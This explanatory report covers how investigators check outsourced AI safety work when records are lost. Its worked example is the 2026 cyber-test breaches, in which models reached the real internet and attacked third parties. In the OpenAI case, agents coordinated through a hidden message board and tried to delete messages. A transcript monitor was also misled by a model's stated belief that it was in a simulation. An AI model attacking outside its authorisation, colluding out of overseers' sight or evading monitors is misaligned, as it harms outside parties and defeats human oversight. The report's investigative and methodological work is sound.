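# Verifying Subcontracted Safety Work in AI Development When Original Records Are Missing

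## Outsourced safety work and the records it leaves

AI developers pay outside firms to do much of the work on their models. Testing companies probe a model for dangerous abilities before release, labelling companies prepare the data it learns from, and hosting or integration firms run the finished product. Some of this work is safety-relevant, meaning that its failure could make a model more dangerous or make the danger harder to see. For example, if a tester tries only weak attacks, the developer will overestimate its safeguards. If annotators mark harmful requests as harmless, a filter trained on their labels will let such requests through.

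Investigators usually check this work afterwards by reading the original records, which are the logs, files and documents that people and systems made while doing it. Some of these records are often missing, so an investigator must rely on surviving evidence, such as the outputs of the work, stray copies, invoices, network logs, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and people's recollections. Inferring past events from such evidence is called reconstruction. How well it works depends on the kind of work, how the record failed and the exact claim someone wants to make.

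The developer is the company that builds the model and is responsible for it, including the work done by others. A contractor is anyone outside the developer who is paid to do part of the work, including contractors' own subcontractors, whom the developer may not know about. In Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper written with an Oxford University research centre, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. The survey had only 18 respondents, from fields including logistics and defence, so it is weak evidence about the largest AI developers.

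### Evaluations

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements with outside assessors. In an independent evaluation, the assessors apply their own methods to an early version of the model. In a methodology review, they read the developer's methods and results and recommend changes. OpenAI chose this for its open-weight model gpt-oss because few organisations outside the big laboratories could have rerun the experiments. In expert probing, specialists try scenarios from their own field and score the model's help in a survey. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a mixed arrangement, in which a contractor builds the test environment and helps the developer run its model there.

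Who holds the records depends on the arrangement. The most informative record is the transcript, which contains a model's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs from one run. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests models from several developers, keeps transcripts on its own evaluation platform, where each researcher can access only the models they have clearance for. OpenAI offers testers "zero-data retention where needed", which ordinarily means that the company does not store the requests and answers. The tester may then hold the only transcripts. In a methodology review, by contrast, the outsiders have only what the developer chose to send them. The developer also holds the documents behind its release decision and the logs of its own attempts to draw out the model's abilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists both among the internal documents that outside evaluators need.

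A final report is a poor substitute for these records unless it describes the set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the model, its reasoning setting, the tools it could use, the safeguards, the budget and the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's prompts, runs its tools and retries failed steps. These details can change a score a great deal. In one cyber test by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A reader who has only the model's name and a percentage cannot tell which budget produced that result.

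An outsider may not know whom to ask for records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors. OpenAI, however, named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers in its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

### Data pipelines

A data pipeline has roughly three steps. Someone collects raw material, someone filters it, and people or programs annotate it by attaching labels ("harmful", "harmless") or ranking answers from better to worse. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the traces each step leaves when the software works properly. Collection records the source of each batch and when it was acquired. Filtering records the settings used and the decisions about what to drop. Annotation produces a schema containing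 the permitted labels, the instructions to annotators and the rule for settling disagreements.

These records establish an item's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people or programs did to it. They also provide traceability, which lets people follow an item back to its sources and forward to its uses. Both are easy to lose without anyone noticing. If the operator of a web crawler changes how it removes duplicates, the developer's next dataset will differ from the last one even though the developer changed nothing. Unless the pipeline logged the state of the source at the time, nobody can tell afterwards that this happened.

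*AIMS.au* (2025), a project on corporate statements about modern slavery, describes an ordinary case of a team buying annotation. The researchers shortlisted two companies, wrote a specification and had the annotation company try it on a small sample. When the experts found significant patterns of error, they revised the specification and repeated the trial. During the work, the company checked random samples internally. A buyer in this position naturally keeps the specification and its revisions, while the company keeps the results of the sample checks and the files on who did the labelling.

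Outsourcing chains in AI are often long. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) found varied forms of outsourcing and offshoring across Europe, Africa and Latin America. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports that African outsourcing firms label data and moderate content mainly for North American and European companies, and attributes outsiders' limited knowledge of the chain to secrecy in the sector. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes people at the far end of the chain, who take small tasks from platforms such as Appen and Microworkers as independent "work providers". These studies examine labour and its conditions, not safety, but they imply that the person who knows who labelled an item, and under which instructions, may be two or three firms away from the developer and have no contract with it.

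### Deployment configuration

A released system's behavior depends on its deployment configuration as well as its weights. The configuration includes the model version that answers a request, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), the sampling settings (which control how random the choice of each next word is), the tools the model may use, and safeguards such as filters on inputs and outputs. A developer can manage all of this itself or leave parts of it to a cloud host, a filter supplier or a firm that builds the model into a product.

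Each of these parties can change the system's behaviour without touching the developer's model. A filter can block or rewrite answers, so the deployed system may differ substantially from the model that evaluators tested alone, as Cesarano and Monperrus stress. A host may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and serve the result under the old name. A routing rule can send some of the traffic to another version. Many of these settings are just the current contents of a field in a control panel, and saving a new value erases the old one unless the system keeps a history.

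Across the three kinds of work, the parties typically divide the records like this:

| Work | Usually with the developer | Usually with contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Saved copy of the tested model; final report; release decision papers; request logs, if it keeps any | Tasks and scoring code; harness; transcripts; network settings of the test environment |
| Data pipelines | Delivered dataset; labelling instructions; its own filter settings; invoices | Collection times and source copies; who labelled what; results of internal sample checks |
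| Deployment configuration | System prompt; tool definitions; intended sampling and filter settings | Routing rules; versions of the serving software; access logs and database change logs |

### How records fail

Sometimes a record is missing because nobody made it. In November 2025 OpenAI split a service behind its developer platform into smaller ones and set one variable wrongly. From then on the platform dropped some entries from customers' audit logs, including those for new access keys, removed users and changed usage limits. According to OpenAI's account of the incident, a second fault had disrupted the alerts, and engineers found the gap only on 19 February 2026, after customers reported it.

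OpenAI rebuilt what it could of the log from other databases, but the cloud host had no detailed change logs. The rebuilt entries don't show who acted or from which network address, and for several types of entry OpenAI could recover only the latest change to each item. An investigator can see from the restored log that someone changed a usage limit, but not who did it or whether the limit had changed before.

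Other records can be lost when the service storing them shuts down. Neptune sold software in which AI teams log their training experiments. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reports that OpenAI had used it for more than a year before agreeing to buy the company. Neptune gave customers of its hosted service three months to move their data. On 6 March 2026 it closed the service and permanently deleted every run, metric, log and uploaded file still there, as Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* confirms.

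A contractor may also have an intact record but be unwilling or unable to share it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) quotes a company that sells object detection for cities. Asked about its training data, the company said it had collected the datasets "with proprietary methods" and to a standard above industry best practice, which gives a buyer nothing to check. Other contractors might be willing to share their records but have signed away the right. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the tester's own work product counts as OpenAI's confidential information, so a tester with a full set of transcripts could not simply pass them to another auditor.

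Finally, a record can be complete and available but false. In the prompts for several cyber tests, Anthropic stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the contractor's environment had left the connection open. Some of the 2026 test breaches began this way. Neither company knew the connection was open. Anyone who later took the stored prompts as proof of isolation would have been wrong, with no visible gap in the records to alert them.

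### Four kinds of claim

How much a missing record matters depends on the claim it was meant to support. A result such as "the model scored 62%" depends on the transcripts, the scoring and the set-up, and it can change when someone rereads the transcripts. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated reliability) was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some successes came from shortcuts in the tasks or their scoring. The reviewers could not have made this correction from the first score sheet alone.

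Old records are mostly unnecessary for checking a claim about the present, such as "this filter is on", because the filter still exists. Anyone with access can send it text that it should block and see whether it does. The test covers only the moment of testing and the route that the text took, which matters if the host splits its traffic. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's measured accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public change log. A measurement at the end of that period would have been a poor guide to how the system performed at the start.

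A claim about a process, such as "two experts checked each label", describes past events, so an investigator can now measure only the traces they left. New experts could relabel a sample and find every label correct, but one careful annotator could have produced the same labels, and two hurried experts could have produced worse ones. The investigator therefore has to infer which history is more likely, and some traces narrow the possibilities more than others. For example, AIMS.au estimates from the payment structure that its annotation company received at least 18 US dollars per hour of annotation, but this figure doesn't show what the annotators earned or how many of them looked at each document.

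Even an exact copy of the output does not help much. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, shows that the file matches what its source published, but the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) warns that it cannot detect changes made before publication. Rerunning the training and comparing the files does not work either, because two runs of the same procedure produce different weights. Processors working in parallel add numbers in varying order, and the tiny rounding differences compound over millions of steps. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that training provenance "cannot be reconstructed after the fact". That seems right for an exact history of a training run, but weaker inferences about parts of it may still be possible.

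The hardest claim to support is that something never happened, such as "no run reached the internet". A single contrary run refutes it, and confirming it requires searching every run with a method that would have detected a connection. Suppose a tester carried out 10,000 runs and kept 9,900 transcripts. Even a flawless search of those leaves 100 runs unexamined, and they are unlikely to be a random sample, since a run that crashed the logging software was probably unusual. Investigators make a coverage error when they miss something because the relevant records were never in the set, and a detection error when they miss it in records they did search. Anthropic made a coverage error in its own review. Its scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts left out a set from runs that also had internet access, and that set contained one more incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million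 transcripts.

### A fictional case

Larkfield, an invented developer, released a model in March 2026. Two months earlier it had hired Brack Testing to measure the model's hacking ability on 200 tasks. In a nine-page report, Brack gave the model a score of 62% and stated that no run had reached the internet. In May Brack went bankrupt, and its cloud provider deleted the transcripts when the bills went unpaid. Larkfield still has the report, a spreadsheet with a pass or fail for each task, Brack's invoices for computing time, and a saved model that it believes is the one Brack tested.

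A second contractor, Osier Data, had labelled 40,000 user requests, which Larkfield used to train a filter against questions about building weapons. The contract required two experts to check each label. Osier passed some of the work to subcontractors and declines to name them. Larkfield has the labelling instructions and a file with one final label per request, but no record of who chose each label.

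A hosting firm runs the public service. In the first two months, its staff changed the system prompt, the sampling settings and the filter's threshold several times, using a control panel that stores only the latest values. Some conversations from those weeks survive, along with the current settings.

In October 2026 an auditor asks Larkfield to support four statements: the model scored 62% before release, two experts checked each label, the weapons filter is active, and no test run reached the internet. The auditor also asks whether the filter was active on 14 April, when a user obtained instructions that it should have blocked.

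## How the 2026 breaches in outsourced cyber tests were found

Larkfield's auditor wanted to know whether any test run had reached the internet. In July 2026 Anthropic had to answer the same question about real tests. It was in a much better position than Larkfield because it still had its transcripts. Even so, its first search missed an incident, and within two months it revised its first explanation of the other incidents.

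The contractor was Irregular, a security firm with offices in Israel and the US that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had wrongly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet connection. In a few runs, models used that connection to break into real organisations' systems.

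### The first search

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its past cyber evaluations for anything similar. According to Anthropic's July report, it found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its report on 30 July.

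The search covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved the three incidents. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's models, attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In a fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In the sixth, an unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target and broke into a stranger's system while looking for it. The earliest of the six runs took place in April.

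### The transcripts it missed

Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have obtained internet access. This was risky, because the company had already been wrong about which tests were connected to the internet. In its September report, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

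In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an independent review, staff found the set that this search had left out. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a third party's machine. The incident took place in January 2026, which makes it the earliest known case, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic was partly at fault for the January incident. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort because it could no longer complete the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run and looked for other ways to complete the task between attempts.

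A wider search then covered roughly 481 million transcripts. It included all transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and logs from subagents (helper models that another model starts). The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

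The scan produced much stronger evidence than the first search, mainly because it depended less on anyone's beliefs about which tests were connected. Its miss rate is harder to estimate. The scan found the four known cases again, which is mildly reassuring, but a scan that catches only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 40% of the time.

The phrase "similar or worse severity" in the September result did not rule out less severe cases, and the transcript review that began in July found some. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* covers an October report in which Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to get into or interfere with US government sites during evaluations. One model had submitted a false tip about a homicide to a police department.

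### Why nobody noticed earlier

Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas of how the tests were set up, which Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding". Irregular's August post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. An open connection may therefore have looked less odd to Irregular than to Anthropic, whose prompts ruled it out. Neither company's account cites a document in which the two had agreed on the network settings. Irregular now plans a clearer process for recording each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the old process left room for doubt.

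The incidents were also rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have about a 10% chance of seeing a breach, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so nobody could closely read 30,000 transcripts of runs that long. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations and report the results.

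Anthropic's rate looks similar, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But neither figure can be used to confirm the other, because Anthropic's total isn't limited to Irregular's advanced simulations, and Irregular doesn't say how many simulations its figure is based on.

Irregular adds that the trouble usually came late in a run, after hundreds of turns. This fits Opus 4.7, which came across the real company only after more than 1,800 actions in the run that Anthropic studied most closely. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because that model reached the internet at about its thirtieth action. Around action 80, it wrote that a page it was trying to use seemed to be on the real internet. Someone who read only the first twentieth of the transcript would have seen this warning, but the model didn't publish the package until roughly action 1,400.

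Even a reviewer with the right transcript would have had trouble picking out the real attack, because the models had instructions to attack something. Irregular reports that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate activity in such tests. Anthropic saw a similar pattern when it ran its cyber classifiers (programs that block hacking requests in its public products) over the transcripts of the first three incidents, and each one flagged more than 40% of the turns. Many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet, so the flags would not have helped a reviewer find the real attack.

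These difficulties all concern the search for a rare misuse of the connection. The connection was presumably there in every run of an affected test, whether or not the model used it, so an engineer could have looked for it from inside the practice network before the first run, without reading any transcripts. Anthropic accepts that careful checks of every route to the internet could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called this a matter of "basic control measures".

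### Disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Google

Other Irregular customers had the same problem. By 7 August, OpenAI had acknowledged that one of its models reached the internet during an Irregular test and compromised a website with the same name as the fictional target. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta confirmed in the first week of August that its model had also reached the internet and compromised an outside organisation, according to Semafor.

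Irregular did not confirm that the list was complete. For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked the company whether other clients were affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents.

In at least one more case, which Google disclosed in September, the company's models attacked a real website during an Irregular test, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*. The article adds that the models stopped after identifying the site as real.

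Some evidence of the overlap was in the systems that the models attacked. In one of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model found user accounts that earlier intruders had apparently created, including one with "ctf", the usual abbreviation for capture the flag, in its address. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances left the accounts, but the published details don't show whether they came from another developer's model or from one of Anthropic's three other runs against the same company.

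Two other incidents from the same summer had different causes. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown software flaw, and in a breach that UK AISI reported in August, the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Other evaluators also checked their records, and at the end of August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

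### Two accounts that don't quite match

Irregular published its post after Anthropic's July report but before Anthropic disclosed the January incident. The two companies describe the same events differently:

| | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Tests involved | A different exercise in each of four incidents, all in one Irregular environment | "A single evaluation scenario" |
| Main cause | A misconfiguration that left internet access open | Internet access left on, and a fictional company name that matched a real domain |
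| Instructions to the model | No internet access; no limits on where to look | The target's name and its addresses inside the practice network |
| Frequency | Seven runs | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations |
| Developers covered | Anthropic only | "A few" customers, unnamed |

Both companies' descriptions of the instructions could be accurate, because a prompt can give the target's location without forbidding the model to look elsewhere.

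Irregular's account of the number of tests is a bigger problem. Irregular traces the issue to one scenario and treats its customers' later disclosures as the same issue, but Anthropic had already described three incidents in three different scenarios on 30 July, and the January incident added a fourth.

The difference is partly one of scope. Irregular states that its post mainly concerns the first of Anthropic's incidents, the one with the matching name. A single scenario could plausibly explain that incident and OpenAI's, which also involved a matching name. But a matching name doesn't explain why Mythos 5 could publish a package on a public registry, or how the research model came to attack a stranger's system. These incidents share the open connection with the first.

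Most likely, a fault in a shared environment exposed several tests, and the company name was an additional mistake in one of them. Details in Anthropic's September report support this, since the January run and the research model's run were different exercises but both models reached the internet by the same path. However, Mythos 5 got out using credentials it found inside its exercise, so more than one setting may have been faulty. A spokesperson for Irregular told Martin that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", which fits the shared-fault explanation better than the post's "single evaluation scenario".

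In the summary of its August post, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's disclosure came weeks after the post. Irregular may not have known about Google's case in August, or it may not have counted Google as relevant. The summary may also have been careless, because Irregular wrote further down that only "some of the relevant parties" had had time to complete their disclosures.

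Neither company has given a full list of the tests that had an open connection, with dates and customers. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of security tests, asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty set-up months later can tell a customer if that customer's runs used it. For the Irregular tests, the public evidence so far is what each developer found in its own transcripts. Searching transcripts can show that a model used the connection, but it could easily miss tests in which the connection was open and no model tried it.

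### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

A transcript can show fairly clearly what a model did, but in its July report Anthropic also explained why. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. It reached this view mainly because the models had repeatedly written, in their reasoning before each action, that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation. If they believed this, they had made an honest mistake after being given false information.

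By September Anthropic had withdrawn that conclusion. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its staff had meanwhile tested the written reasoning against other evidence, mostly by rerunning the same models on parts of the old transcripts.

To examine how Mythos 5 had interpreted what it saw, researchers in one experiment showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but something during the run led it to interpret the same evidence differently.

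The researchers also used resampling, in which they restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing what it sees there, and record what it does next. They went back to the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. The model stopped publishing the package by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

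Opus 4.7's behaviour needed a different explanation, because it had written openly that its target was a real company. When researchers stopped the transcript at various points and asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had authorised it, it acknowledged every time that no one had. Adding a notice that prohibited access reduced how often it engaged with the real site from about 69% to 23%. This suggests that Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission without examining that assumption.

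In its July report, Anthropic cited the research model as a reason for cautious optimism because it had recognised a real company and stopped of its own accord. When the researchers restarted the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but Anthropic had treated what was perhaps a lucky outcome as a sign of how the model behaves. Google's account of models that realised their mistake and stopped may have the same weakness if it rests on single runs.

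Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the open connection. The first, which it calls biased reasoning, is a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the model continue. The second, recklessness, is a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic hasn't studied the January incident in the same depth.

The new explanation is better supported than the old one but has weak points. The models' answers changed with the wording of the questions. In the resampling experiments, each model started from a history of its own bad behaviour, which may have made it more likely to continue. Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to classify the results and couldn't check them all by hand. Its attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 doubted what it was writing. All of these experiments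 took place after the event, so they show how the models tend to respond in such situations but are only indirect evidence of what caused the original actions.

Misplaced trust in a model's written reasoning can also cause a search to miss incidents. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation and judged that nothing harmful was happening. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the research model's run, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written down the harm it had caused. An investigator would therefore do well to search the transcripts both with and without the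 reasoning.

### Findings still to come

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the companies involved. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four of its incidents. Anthropic says the agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

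No METR findings on the incidents had turned up by early November 2026. METR published two other pieces on Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on a document that Anthropic wrote in August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concerns the speed of the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the investigation of the breaches. Anthropic redacted from that assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If similar terms apply to the incident report, readers may be unable to check METR's conclusions.

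Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely but had not published it by early November. On 3 November, the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the breaches on human error and time pressure, Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports. He said the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended for the specific tests" and called the fix "very straightforward". He did not identify the tests and has so far released few technical details.

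## Judging whether surviving records are complete and genuine

Most findings about the 2026 breaches rest on transcripts that the developers kept themselves. Before relying on these transcripts, an investigator needs to know whether they are complete and genuine. A set of records is complete for a given claim if it contains every record that could affect the conclusion. A record is genuine if it comes from its stated source and nobody has altered it since.

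Either property can fail without the other. Brack's spreadsheet has a pass or fail for all 200 of Larkfield's tasks, so it is complete as a list of results. If someone changed ten fails to passes, the spreadsheet would still be complete but no longer authentic. The surviving conversations from Larkfield's public service may all be faithful copies while the conversation from 14 April, when the filter may have failed, is missing. Even a complete and authentic set can mislead if its source was mistaken, as Anthropic was when it wrote prompts that ruled out internet access.

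An incomplete set of records leads to coverage errors, like the one in Anthropic's first review, which never searched the transcripts of the January incident. Detection errors, in which a search misses something in the records it did cover, are easier to reduce because reviewers can search again with better instructions or a different reader. They can correct a coverage error only by finding the missing records, and the set may contain no sign that those records exist.

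### Checking one record against another

A second record of the same events can reveal such gaps. The investigator samples entries at random from one record and looks for a match for each in the other. For example, a network log might list every connection a test machine opened, and each connection should match an action in some transcript. If 30 of 100 sampled connections have no match, the transcripts are probably missing about 30% of the connections, unless the search for matches was poor.

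Sampling from the network log measures how complete the transcripts are. It can't reveal connections that the log failed to record, so the investigator has to check the log by sampling from the transcripts. The two records should also be independent, meaning that whatever destroyed an entry in one is unlikely to have destroyed its counterpart in the other. Two exports from the same database would match even if the database had lost half its entries.

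Investigators used this test at OpenAI in August 2026, after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days working at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Both organizations are non-profits that study AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods and the gaps in their evidence.

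OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and roughly 700 later joined the attack. The investigators therefore had two records of the same events: a copy of this improvised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and transcripts that a different system had logged.

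### The transcripts OpenAI chose first

OpenAI initially provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a sender among the transcripts.

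Fifteen messages are a small sample, and the search for who wrote them was imperfect. When OpenAI searched more thoroughly, it found who wrote six of the 15. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches this search also missed, the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

Because transcripts were missing, the investigators misunderstood some of what they did see. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. The fuller set showed that it was an agent's name, and that an agent using it had sent hundreds of assignments to others. Cotra said the team learned of the agents' complex organisation only on its last day at the offices, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report republished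 by The Indian Express.

The test also helped the investigators obtain more records. On 3 August they had asked OpenAI for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. In effect, OpenAI could choose between assurance levels, which are stated degrees of confidence tied to the evidence. It chose to continue without the broader data because collecting everything would have taken substantially longer. After OpenAI's own test produced the 30% figure, the company invited the investigators back to examine a larger set.

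### The larger set

OpenAI selected the new set with a text search for the message board's address, which returned 1,196 transcripts. With the earlier ones, this gave the investigators about 1,300. They drew another 100 messages from the week of 7 to 13 July, leaving out shared files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for each message's origin.

The agent traced 93 of the messages to the exact action that posted each one. For six more, it identified only the agent responsible, and it couldn't trace the last one. The rows of METR's detailed breakdown add up to 101, perhaps because one message, which a background program posted after its agent's transcript had ended, fits two categories.

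Since 99 of the 100 messages came from agents in the set, METR concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But their transcripts were incomplete. Some ended too early, in one case about two hours before a message the agent had apparently posted. Others lost entries when the agent's machine reset to an earlier state. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could see messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

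METR therefore estimates that it had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. A separate calculation, based on the timing and length of the resets, put the loss from resets alone at 3–4%, which is consistent with the tracing result.

### How much a sample of 100 can show

Suppose that an auditor samples 100 entries and traces 92. The best estimate for the whole record is 92%, but another sample might have given 88% or 95%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true values that fit such a result. For a sample of $n$ entries and a traced share $p$, its limits are

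$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $p = 0.92$ and $n = 100$, the middle of the interval is 0.904 and each side extends 0.054 from it, so the range is about 85% to 96%. If the auditor sampled 1,000 entries and traced the same share, the range would narrow to about 90% to 94%.

For METR's 93 exact matches, the interval is about 86% to 97%. "A bit over 90%" is a fair central estimate, but the true share could be several points lower. For the 99 messages with a known agent, the interval is 94.6% to 99.8%, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports.

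These ranges account only for random sampling error, not for false matches or for activity that left no message to sample, such as reading the board without posting. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, for example through files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the package store, and METR's scans of the transcripts suggested that little took place outside the store.

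Another weakness is that OpenAI selected the larger set by searching for the board's address. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would therefore appear in neither record. The earlier set might contain some such agents, because OpenAI had chosen it by signs of intrusion, but the sample of messages couldn't show how many were still missing.

Hugging Face's own logs could help test whether the transcripts are complete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the company counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An investigator could sample those actions and look for each one in the transcripts, which would measure coverage of the attack itself instead of the messages about it. The transcripts do support one detail of Hugging Face's account, that it cut off the agents' access on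 13 July.

The investigators were using the board to judge the transcripts, so they needed to check the board too. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights over computers that ran the package store, so they could probably have deleted messages. METR's scans found agents trying to delete or edit messages, but none that succeeded. However, METR had no transcripts from the later break-in, so it could not rule out deletions.

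The transcripts can also be used to check whether messages are missing from the board. METR compiled a list of about 110,000 messages from them, far more than the board contained. It attributes the surplus mainly to posts that failed, for instance because they were too long, and partly to duplicates, but deleted messages would also create a surplus. An investigator could tell these explanations apart by sampling the list, looking for each message on the board, and checking in the transcript whether any missing one had posted successfully.

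### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct all the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, it would have been hard to put events from different transcripts in order or work out which agent had influenced which.

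The investigators filled the gaps using moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date or receiving a freshly dated reply from a website. They spread the time between two such moments evenly over the steps in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 200, step 150 would get the time 14:05.

They checked the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours, about 139,000 times. The median error was around 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so in most trials the hidden time had close neighbours. Estimates could be far worse near the start or end of a transcript, or where known times were sparse. The largest error was about nine hours.

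In a smaller check, the investigators asked OpenAI, which had records they lacked, for the true times of 20 actions. They had read ten of the times directly from a transcript and estimated the other ten. The direct readings were accurate to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes. This was useful outside confirmation, but it tested only ten estimates. If 5% of the estimates were badly wrong, a sample of ten would miss the problem about 60% of the time.

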